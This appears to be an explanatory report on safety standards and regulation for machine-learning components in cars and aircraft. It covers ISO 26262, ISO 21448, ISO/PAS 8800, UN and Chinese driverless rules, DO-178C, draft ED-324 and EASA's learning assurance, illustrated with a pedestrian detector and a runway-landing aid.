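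Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate how to use such results with a driverless regional train. They consider overall robustness too broad to measure, so they divide it into specific conditions, such as fog and heavy rain, and write testable requirements. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the whole system may be unclear. A 3-point drop in rain matters less if radar can still detect the person than if the camera is the only sensor. They therefore want safety, AI and railway specialists to judge the evidence together.

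## What must be shown for an AI system in a road vehicle?

Three ISO documents cover ways in which the pedestrian detector can cause an accident. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of problem in the AI components.

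Suppose a car is driving west on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the road ahead. Glare turns part of the camera image pure white. A woman steps off the kerb and appears as a thin dark outline against the white, and the car doesn't brake. The document that applies depends on what caused the car's failure to brake.

| Document | What it covers | A possible cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|
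| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A bug in the exposure control makes the picture too bright |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | The camera meets its specification but cannot record very bright and very dark areas at once |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Faults and insufficiencies of AI elements | The network has seen few pictures taken towards the sun and gives the woman too low a score |

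### Malfunctions: ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers first describe what the vehicle could do wrong, regardless of which part causes it. They then rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in the driving situation where the event is hazardous. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

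Together, the ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, reproduces the table for combining them. If the three numbers add up to 10, the event gets ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets "QM", for quality management, which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

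The braking system might get these ratings (they are invented):

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian in ordinary daylight | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | ASIL A |
| No braking for a pedestrian in low sun | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Hard braking for no reason, with traffic close behind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |

Low sun is rarer than ordinary daylight but leads to a higher level, because it dazzles the driver as well as the camera. An analyst who overlooked this and rated the event C1 would get a total of 6, or QM. A component that contributes to several events must meet the highest of their levels, so the detector would need ASIL C unless a separate function limited the braking it could trigger.

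Like a SIL, an ASIL limits random hardware failures (below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C) and prescribes how rigorous software development must be. These methods work well for the exposure-control bug, because a requirement would state how quickly the camera must adapt to bright light, and a test with a strong lamp would show that it does not. They are little help if the camera and its software meet every requirement and the woman is still almost invisible.

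### Unsafe scenarios: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to make the known unsafe scenarios safe and to find as many of the unknown unsafe ones as possible.

Low sun is a known unsafe scenario once engineers realise that glare can hide a pedestrian. They can fit a sensor that records a wider range of brightness, add radar, or restrict the conditions in which the function operates. If tests show that the remaining risk is acceptable, low sun becomes a known safe scenario. But the windows of an office block might reflect the sun into the camera on a street that runs north. That scenario could remain unknown until a test car happens to drive past at the right time of day.

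ISO 21448 also requires further assessment of a hazard if its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero, however rare the situation. Many hazards that ISO 26262 rates as QM therefore still need a SOTIF analysis.

A QM rating doesn't prove that an AI component is harmless, as an example from the Qualcomm engineers shows. A car on a road that runs beside a motorway and resembles it mistakes its position and offers a hands-off driving feature meant for motorways, and the driver accepts. The event is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, which makes it QM. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk. The engineers traced one possible cause to what the AI had learned, and they added a requirement that the car confirm its location with several kinds of sensor. They assumed that the original risk was too high and did not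 measure it.

Developers can use one of several principles to justify a limit on the remaining risk, and their choice can determine whether a detector that often fails in low sun is acceptable. Under "positive risk balance", a function's safety benefits must outweigh the new risks it brings, so the detector could pass if it prevented enough accidents at other times. Keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" is stricter. If a slightly more expensive camera would solve the problem, the carmaker would have to fit it even though the overall balance was already positive.

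### AI components: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in safety-related electronics in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It tailors ISO 26262 to AI malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to AI insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, because ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on sensing the surroundings. Similarly, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that estimates how much charge a battery has left.

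A developer has to decide where ordinary ISO 26262 work ends and ISO/PAS 8800 begins. In the pedestrian detector, the trained network and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800. The brake controller is conventional software and stays under ISO 26262. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 identifies how the parts of ISO 26262 on system and software development need to change for machine learning.

#### From the sun to the collision

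ISO/PAS 8800 describes how an AI component can cause harm as a chain of events. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, set out its first steps. A triggering condition exposes a weakness in the AI, either a fault or a functional insufficiency, and the AI then makes an error. The error can then spread through the AI system and make the vehicle behave dangerously. For the woman on the shopping street, the chain might be:

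1. The sun shines straight into the camera (the triggering condition).
2. The network has learned too little about people with the light behind them (the functional insufficiency).
3. It gives the woman a score of 0.4, when the threshold is 0.5 (the AI error).
4. The tracking software needs three detections in a row to confirm a person, so it reports nobody.
5. The car doesn't brake (the hazardous behaviour).

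Engineers can break this chain by improving the training data, letting the tracker accept weaker evidence in glare, or letting radar trigger the brakes. The chain also explains why some AI errors are harmless. If the network misses the woman in one picture after confirming her in earlier ones, the tracker can fill the gap.

#### Deriving the requirements

"Work in low sun" is too vague to test, so the developer has to turn it into measurable AI safety requirements. Their sources include the safety requirements for the vehicle function, a definition of the inputs the AI will receive, the safety analysis, and problems that appear in use.

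The Qualcomm engineers work through this for the AI that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain. Their requirements include:

- **Robustness:** accuracy must fall by less than 1 per cent when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres.
- **Reliability:** at least 99 per cent of decisions must be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours.
- **Consistency:** accuracy must not differ by more than 2 per cent between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads.
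- **Response to doubt:** if the confidence score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

One of the two limits in the reliability requirement is far stricter than the other. The AI produces at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a decision, 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, whereas the other limit allows one. The engineers present their figures only as a proof of concept and propose to tighten them if tests show too much risk.

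A better starting point is the risk on the road. For low sun, a developer could estimate the collision rate as

collisions per hour = *n* × *p* × *q*

where *n* is how often per hour a pedestrian steps in front of the car in low sun, *p* is the probability that the detector misses the person until it is too late, and *q* is the probability that the driver doesn't brake in time either. Suppose that the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, such encounters happen once in 5,000 hours, and a dazzled driver fails to react one time in ten. The detector may then miss at most one person in 200. These figures are invented, and *p* refers to whole encounters rather than single pictures.

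At Level 3 on the usual scale of driving automation, the car drives itself and the driver need not watch the road but must take over on request. If nobody is watching when the woman steps out, *q* is close to 1, and the detector must miss no more than one person in 2,000.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to do this calculation for a particular car. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other vehicle-level standards. It also considers AI applications too varied, and the technology too changeable, for detailed requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI. The paper argues that existing standards don't do this for Level 3 cars. The gap is serious because a developer can follow every later step carefully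 and still be working towards the wrong error rate.

#### The dataset life cycle

ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for training and test data, much like that of software. It requires two-way links between AI safety requirements and data requirements. Engineers who change a requirement about low sun can then find the images it affects, and when they remove images, they can see which requirements this may compromise.

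| Activity | What it could involve for low sun |
|---|---|
| Set requirements | Include pedestrians at several distances with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon |
| Design | Decide which cities, seasons, cameras and labelling rules to use |
| Implement | Collect and label the pictures |
| Verify | Check that the finished data meet the requirements |
| Validate | Check that data meeting those requirements are suitable for training and testing the detector |
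| Maintain | Add new pictures when the camera or the conditions of use change |

Developers also carry out a safety analysis of the data to find shortcomings that could make the detector dangerous. In low sun, the people who label the pictures may not see the woman either. If they don't label her, the network learns that a faint outline in the glare is not a person. The test data will contain the same mistake, so a detector that misses her will be scored as correct. One remedy is to label difficult pictures with the help of a laser scanner or a second camera facing away from the sun.

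#### Safety analysis and testing

In the safety analysis of the AI system, engineers look for errors, their causes and suitable countermeasures. They can use established methods such as fault tree analysis, which starts with a failure, such as the detector missing a pedestrian, and works back to possible causes. Another is failure mode and effects analysis, where they trace the consequences of a single fault, such as a badly calibrated camera. Engineers also use test results in the analysis because they can't find a network's weaknesses by inspecting its parameters.

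Some evidence suggests that brightness deserves attention. Priyadershi and colleagues altered 1,996 real driving clips and gave them to a driving model that outputs its planned action in words. Changes in brightness altered the planned action in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for motion blur. This is only indirect evidence about low sun, because glare affects part of a picture far more than the rest, and a different action is not necessarily dangerous.

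Developers test the network alone, then the complete AI system, and then check that the AI safety requirements achieve their purpose in the larger system around it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both physical and virtual tests. On a test track, for example, low sun occurs only briefly each day and in clear weather. A simulator can put the sun anywhere, but the results are useful only if the simulator reproduces how light scatters inside the real lens and on a dirty windscreen.

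ISO/PAS 8800 also has an informative annex of design measures. ISO's table of contents for the 2024 draft lists detecting inputs unlike the training data, making confidence scores more accurate, and checking for differences after moving a network to the car's computer. For low sun, the most useful measure may be simple, conventional software that detects when too much of the picture is white and signals the car not to rely on the camera.

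#### After the car is on sale

Under ISO/PAS 8800, safety work continues after cars are on the road. Manufacturers have to collect field data, assess new risks and respond to unacceptable ones. If they retrain the network, they must test and approve the modified system again before releasing it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that the structured argument for the AI's safety also covers the system's whole life cycle, so new evidence from the road can show that an earlier assumption was wrong.

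Missed pedestrians are hard to monitor because the detector gives no signal when it misses someone, so the manufacturer needs another sign that something went wrong. The car could save its pictures whenever radar detects an object that the camera has missed, or whenever the driver brakes hard while the detector indicates a clear road. Neither method will catch every miss, and both require permission and enough bandwidth to send the pictures.

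### Rules for cars that drive themselves

ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system rather than just its AI. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) describes it as guidance on developing and validating such a system, with a focus on Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback within its operational design domain. The guidance starts from general safety goals and includes cybersecurity. Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, and was published in 2025.

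None of these ISO documents is law, but on 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two legal instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. New UN Regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so No. 185 is unlikely to apply before early 2027.

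Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the evidence the Global Technical Regulation requires: a safety management system in the company, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into use. A manufacturer could use its ISO/PAS 8800 work on low sun in that safety case. The rules don't apply to the pedestrian detector while it only assists a human driver, but they would if it became part of a self-driving car.

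The term "unreasonable risk" leaves much to the authorities' judgement. The international motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but regards them as the start of a developing framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties have no fixed start date for cars, which come under Section B of the Act's Annex I. ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, says the duties take effect for vehicle safety components on 2 August 2028, which is misleading for cars.

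### China's mandatory standard

In China, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and test in simulation, at test sites and on roads. They must also design the controls and warnings to prevent misuse. Level 3 systems must check that the driver is ready to take over.

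Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, sees the UN, American and Chinese rules converging on the safety case. In 新浪汽车's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), he describes a shift from checking a product against a list of clauses to making the company prove that the product is safe. The company has to explain why the car is safe within its operational design domain, what evidence and assumptions support that claim, and how much risk remains. A manufacturer that knew glare from low sun hid pedestrians could no longer rely on passing a fixed set of track tests. Li adds that the Chinese standard will make monitoring and reporting after sale a legal duty.

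### New standards and a numerical target

ISO is revising all three of its main documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2024) shows that a project for a new edition of Part 9 of ISO 26262 was registered in October 2024. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025) dates the start of work on a new ISO 21448 to October 2025. ISO/PAS 8800 is due for revision, and ISO has begun a series of full International Standards on the same subject. It registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. Part 1 will define terms, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning.

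The committee has also started two technical reports. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) should help companies that find the current text too abstract, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) covers measurement.

China is leading an international project with a similar aim. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from September, describes it as the first international standard on automotive AI safety under Chinese leadership. Chinese and American experts jointly lead the project, and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries are taking part. The report gives no ISO number, so it is unclear whether the project belongs to the new 8800 series.

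Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says in the report that the project will set numerical indicators for AI safety. He calls the failure rate one of the most important measures for automated driving and gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would have to divide this limit among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

Neither Li nor the report defines an "incident", and the target's meaning depends almost entirely on that word. If an incident is a collision with injuries, the target is very lax, because a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year could have 40,000 such collisions annually and still meet it. If it is any wrong output from the detector, the target is impossibly strict, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 360 million in 10,000 hours. If it is a dangerous failure in the sense of IEC 61508,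 the permitted rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level.

The Qualcomm engineers use a limit of the same order as an illustration, one "undesired event" per million kilometres, or one per 20,000 hours at an average of 50 km/h. They don't define the event either.

Dividing the limit among scenarios is also difficult because drivers encounter them at different rates. Suppose the pedestrian detector gets a quarter of the system's limit, and a fifth of that quarter is assigned to low sun, which makes up 2 per cent of the fleet's driving time. The detector is then allowed one incident per 4,000 hours of low-sun driving. Someone who commutes east in the morning and west in the evening might spend 20 per cent of their driving time facing the sun. For that car, low sun alone would use up half of the entire system's limit, although the fleet as a whole could still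 meet it.

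## What must be shown for an AI system in aviation?

Aviation authorities must approve an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers, so manufacturers and authorities need to agree in advance on what counts as enough evidence. They settled this long ago for conventional software. The EU's regulator, EASA, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have started with opposite approaches to machine learning, and the industry standard that could give them a common approach, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft.

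One example is a landing aid in which a camera in the aircraft's nose films the ground ahead, a neural network locates the runway in each picture, and a display shows the pilots how far they are from the correct approach path. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the uses of AI in aviation, along with spotting debris on runways and resolving conflicts between aircraft.

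### From the aircraft to the code

ARP4754, SAE's standard for developing aircraft systems, starts with the functions of the whole aircraft. Engineers pass requirements down from these functions to each system, and then to items of software and hardware. A companion standard, ARP4761, describes the safety analyses. In one of these, the functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function can fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. The classification determines the development assurance level (DAL), which determines how much of the software standard, DO-178C, the developers must apply.

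| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition changes a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision comes out both true and false |
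| C | Major: injuries, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, for reference only | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | None |

The probabilities apply to large aeroplanes. The level depends heavily on how the crew will use a system. If pilots rely on the landing aid in fog, a plausible but wrong position could lead them to fly into the ground, so the function needs Level A. If the aid only supplements their view through the windscreen, a wrong position is mostly a distraction, and Level D might be enough.

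DO-178C requires traceability in both directions between requirements and code, and structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise that code. Suppose the landing aid displays guidance only if the camera is working, the network has found a runway and the aircraft is below 600 metres. One test with all three conditions true runs the display statement, which satisfies Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the decision is false. Level A needs four tests, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition being false while the other two are true.

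Engineers write these tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests run. Code that no test runs is a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Coverage is therefore one of the main safeguards against unintended behaviour.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents DO-178 as evidence that complex systems can meet verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds, and says AI regulation lacks such thresholds. But the numbers in the table are part of the system-level analysis. For software, DO-178C, like IEC 61508, prescribes rigour and sets no failure rate.

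### Why learned components do not fit

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint AI committee in 2019. The committee began with a "statement of concerns", published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research consortium, had done a similar analysis a year earlier. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, reports that both groups concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

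The landing aid has the same problems with specification and traceability as the pedestrian detector. Structural coverage also stops working as a safeguard, because running the network on a single picture can give 100 per cent coverage. Coverage testing therefore won't reveal whether the network has learned to recognise runways partly by the mown grass beside them.

The committee was also concerned about combining learned and conventional systems. An autopilot has to use or reject each position it receives from the network, and a network being right 99 per cent of the time is not enough to determine whether to use a particular position.

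Most trained neural networks produce the same output whenever they are given the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe their outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore mistaken when it argues that neural networks don't meet this condition, which it says DO-178C assumes. The paper is more convincing when it quotes an earlier EASA study with the Swiss company Daedalean, which found the link between requirements and implementation to be "statistical rather than deterministic". For example, developers of the landing aid can repeat its answers but cannot derive them from the requirements.

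### The draft industry standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is the committee's response. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, describes the standard's scope. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. It applies only to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for the training data, and does not allow the model to learn in service. It goes no higher than Level C, so the developer can't use it if the hazard assessment puts the landing aid at Level A or B. The committee left human factors and information security to separate reports.

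#### The life cycle

The draft adds a layer, called the machine learning constituent, between the system and its software and hardware items. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the landing aid, that would include the network, the code that crops and scales each picture, and the code that turns the network's output into a position. Engineers assure all of this as a single unit.

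Conventional system engineering supplies the requirements for the constituent. The developers design its architecture, prepare the data, and build and train the model. They also check that the requirements are correct and complete (validation) and that the data and the trained model meet them (verification). DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, then apply unchanged to the items that will fly.

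The handover to those two standards needs special care. Developers might train the network with 32-bit numbers and then round them to 8 bits so that it runs fast enough on the aircraft's computer. Each software item could do its rounded arithmetic exactly as specified, and the complete network could still place the runway a few metres to the left of its true position. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to compare the implemented model with the trained one after integration, because they cannot find such a difference by checking the items one at a time.

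#### The link to system safety

The hazard assessment changes little, and the draft has a defined interface with the current edition of ARP4761, which EUROCAE (2025) covers in a video for engineers. Sensors and processors still have random failure rates. The model is harder to fit into this assessment. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, so it would have no failure rate, but they also treat safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors.

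These two positions are compatible if the requirement itself permits some errors. The model is then "correct" when it stays within the permitted rate, and the safety analysis has to deal with the errors that remain. Suppose that the landing aid may give a badly wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and that the aircraft makes one approach every two flight hours. The rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or 50 times the limit for a major failure. To bring it within the limit, an independent check, for example against the satellite position, would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors. (The figures are invented.)

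#### Consultation and delay

SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members to comment until mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. The June date has passed, and EUROCAE now aims to publish by 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting due on 7 December.

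Two reports that should help companies apply the standard, one with supporting information and one on use cases, are not due until June 2027. If the committee meets its December target, early users will work without them for six months.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA started writing guidance in a series of "concept papers" before the industry standard existed. The papers group AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. The second issue, from March 2024, defines Levels 1 and 2 in detail and outlines Level 3. A later summary for Asian and Pacific authorities (EASA, 2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that plays no part in decisions.

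| Level | Division of work | What the landing aid might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision | Sort an archive of landing videos |
| 1A | The AI adds to what a person perceives | Outline the runway on the display |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose, and the person decides and acts | Suggest breaking off the approach |
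| 2A | The AI acts to help a person reach their goal, and the person can override it at any time | Steer along the approach the pilot has selected |
| 2B | The person and the AI work towards a shared goal, and the person can still override it | Propose another runway as the wind changes, settle the choice with the pilot and steer there |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person can step in | Land a cargo drone while someone on the ground responds to alerts |
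| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision | Land the drone with nobody watching |

The AI level is separate from the DAL. An aid that only outlines the runway is at Level 1A, but it needs DAL A if pilots depend on it in fog. EASA adjusts its demands to both levels. Only the trustworthiness analysis, which includes safety, security and ethics assessments, must always be done in full.

EASA found that developers had no accepted way to meet some of the objectives for the most critical functions. It therefore said it would not at first accept any learned constituent containing items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would accept only DAL D. Developers also may not assign an item inside the constituent a lower level than the constituent's own.

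EASA's limit matches the draft industry standard, ED-324, for aircraft but not for air traffic control. Ground software has its own scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), where 1 is the most demanding. The ED-324 draft covers software up to SWAL 2, whereas the second issue of EASA's guidance excludes both SWAL 1 and SWAL 2. A SWAL 2 tool for controllers could therefore meet the whole draft standard and still be unacceptable under EASA's guidance.

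### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's method, called learning assurance, requires the developer to show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting constituent must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and withstand disturbances.

Engineers usually draw the development of a conventional system as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. Learning assurance has two Vs side by side, which form a W. The first covers the trained model and the second its implementation on the aircraft's hardware. For the landing aid, the steps could look like this:

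1. Engineers define the operating conditions and the performance they need, such as paved runways in daylight, from 5 kilometres out, with a position error of at most 10 metres.
2. They collect and label pictures, check them against written data requirements, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. They choose the type of model and the performance measures, and record which training software they use. They must qualify that software if they want to rely on it as evidence.
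4. They train the network.
5. They test it on independent pictures, estimate how far its performance could fall on new ones, and measure how much small disturbances change its output. This completes the first V.
6. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
7. They repeat the tests on that computer and integrate the network with the conventional software.
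8. They review the evidence on data and training again, then test the whole constituent against the requirements from the first step.

If the processor changed after approval, the engineers would have to work out which of these steps to repeat. The network stays fixed in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that developers must train any update offline and introduce it as a controlled, documented change.

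#### Covering the operating conditions

The first two steps do much of what traceability does in DO-178C. Engineers can't trace a particular output to a requirement, but they can show that the aircraft was within the operational design domain, the conditions for which they trained and tested the network. This evidence is weaker than traceability because the network can still be wrong about an ordinary runway on a clear day.

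*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. One approach EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small cells and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each. As with the pedestrian detector's street scenes, the number of combinations grows quickly. Dividing five parameters, such as distance and sun angle, into ten intervals each gives 100,000 cells. If each cell needs 30 pictures, that requires 3 million pictures, and ten parameters would require 300 billion.

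The parameters are hard to choose. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, criticises EASA for giving only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned part. "Operates in light rain" is clear to a pilot, but an engineer preparing the data has to translate it into drops on the lens, reflections on wet tarmac and loss of contrast, and may leave one out.

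#### Generalisation and the MLEAP project

The objective on generalisation, LM-04, calls for a quantitative bound on how much worse the network could perform on new data than in development. For a finished network and a test set that played no part in training, statistics provides a simple one. With 95 per cent confidence,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of independent test pictures. If the network is wrong on 1 per cent of 100,000 pictures, the true rate is at most about 1.4 per cent. But the pictures must come from the same conditions as real flights, and successive pictures from one approach are far from independent. If the 100,000 pictures come from only 500 approaches, they contain much less evidence than the formula suggests.

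A bound that relies on the training data alone is much harder to obtain, because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced. In the simplest version, the natural logarithm of the number of possible networks is added to ln 20 under the square root. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With a million training pictures, the bound then exceeds the training error by 330 percentage points, which makes it uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. More refined bounds reduce this term by making assumptions about the network or the training method.

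The EU-funded research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) looked for practical methods to address generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of models and algorithms. Its final report dates from May 2024, according to the references in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). More than a year later, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the industry committee had still not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, which cover the most critical functions. In its 2026 summary, EASA calls MLEAP's topics central to making AI assurance practicable, but names no method it now accepts for them.

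One reason for the caution is the amount of testing required. To show by testing alone that the landing aid fails on fewer than one approach in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. To show that it fails on fewer than one in a billion, the developer needs 3 billion, or about 75 years of landings at roughly 40 million airline flights a year.

### From concept papers to rules

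The concept papers are not binding. Until formal rules exist, EASA applies the papers' objectives to individual projects through "special conditions", which an authority writes when its normal specifications do not cover a new technology. The British regulator, UK CAA, also uses this approach. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* states that current specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning, and it draws on EASA's framework to fill the gap.

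On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August and describes it as the last concept paper under its current roadmap (EASA, 2026).

The most contentious idea in it may be "net safety benefit". mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, explains that certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

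If the landing aid prevented enough bad landings, it might move from DAL B, where EASA has not accepted machine learning, to DAL C, where it has. The argument for this is that refusing a useful system also leads to deaths. But developers would have to estimate the benefit mostly before the aid entered service, and an optimistic estimate would reduce the rigour applied to a system whose failures are no less dangerous. The essay mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs without influencing the flight, as a way to collect real data first.

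The formal rules come in two parts. EASA published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It gave the industry three months to comment, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The notice contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and, according to EASA, responds to the AI Act's technical requirements, which apply to aircraft only through aviation law.

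A second proposal would connect these specifications to the existing rules for each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would follow in 2026. In September, EASA's summary for the Asian and Pacific authorities still listed only the first proposal, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as "moving toward domain-specific requirements". Without the second proposal, a manufacturer has general specifications but no aircraft rule that applies them.

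The rules also depend on the industry standard, ED-324, which EASA would like to recognise as a way of complying. EASA told the committee it was worried about the timetable, and insisted that the standard continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems.

### How the FAA differs

The FAA started later. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as "top down, standards first" and the US approach as "bottom up, applications first". The FAA prefers to keep existing processes wherever they work and to settle new questions in an "issue paper" for each project, and general standards can follow once it has seen real cases.

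The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and begins with learned AI. It recommends starting with less critical functions and lower-risk operations, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and develop the system.

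In an early test case, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its requirements and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The network still had to meet the normal assurance level.

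This shows that a neural network can pass the existing process, but under unusually favourable conditions. The function is at DAL D, the pilots make the decision, and the old algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test input. The landing aid has no such algorithm to check against. One of the paper's three authors also works for Collins.

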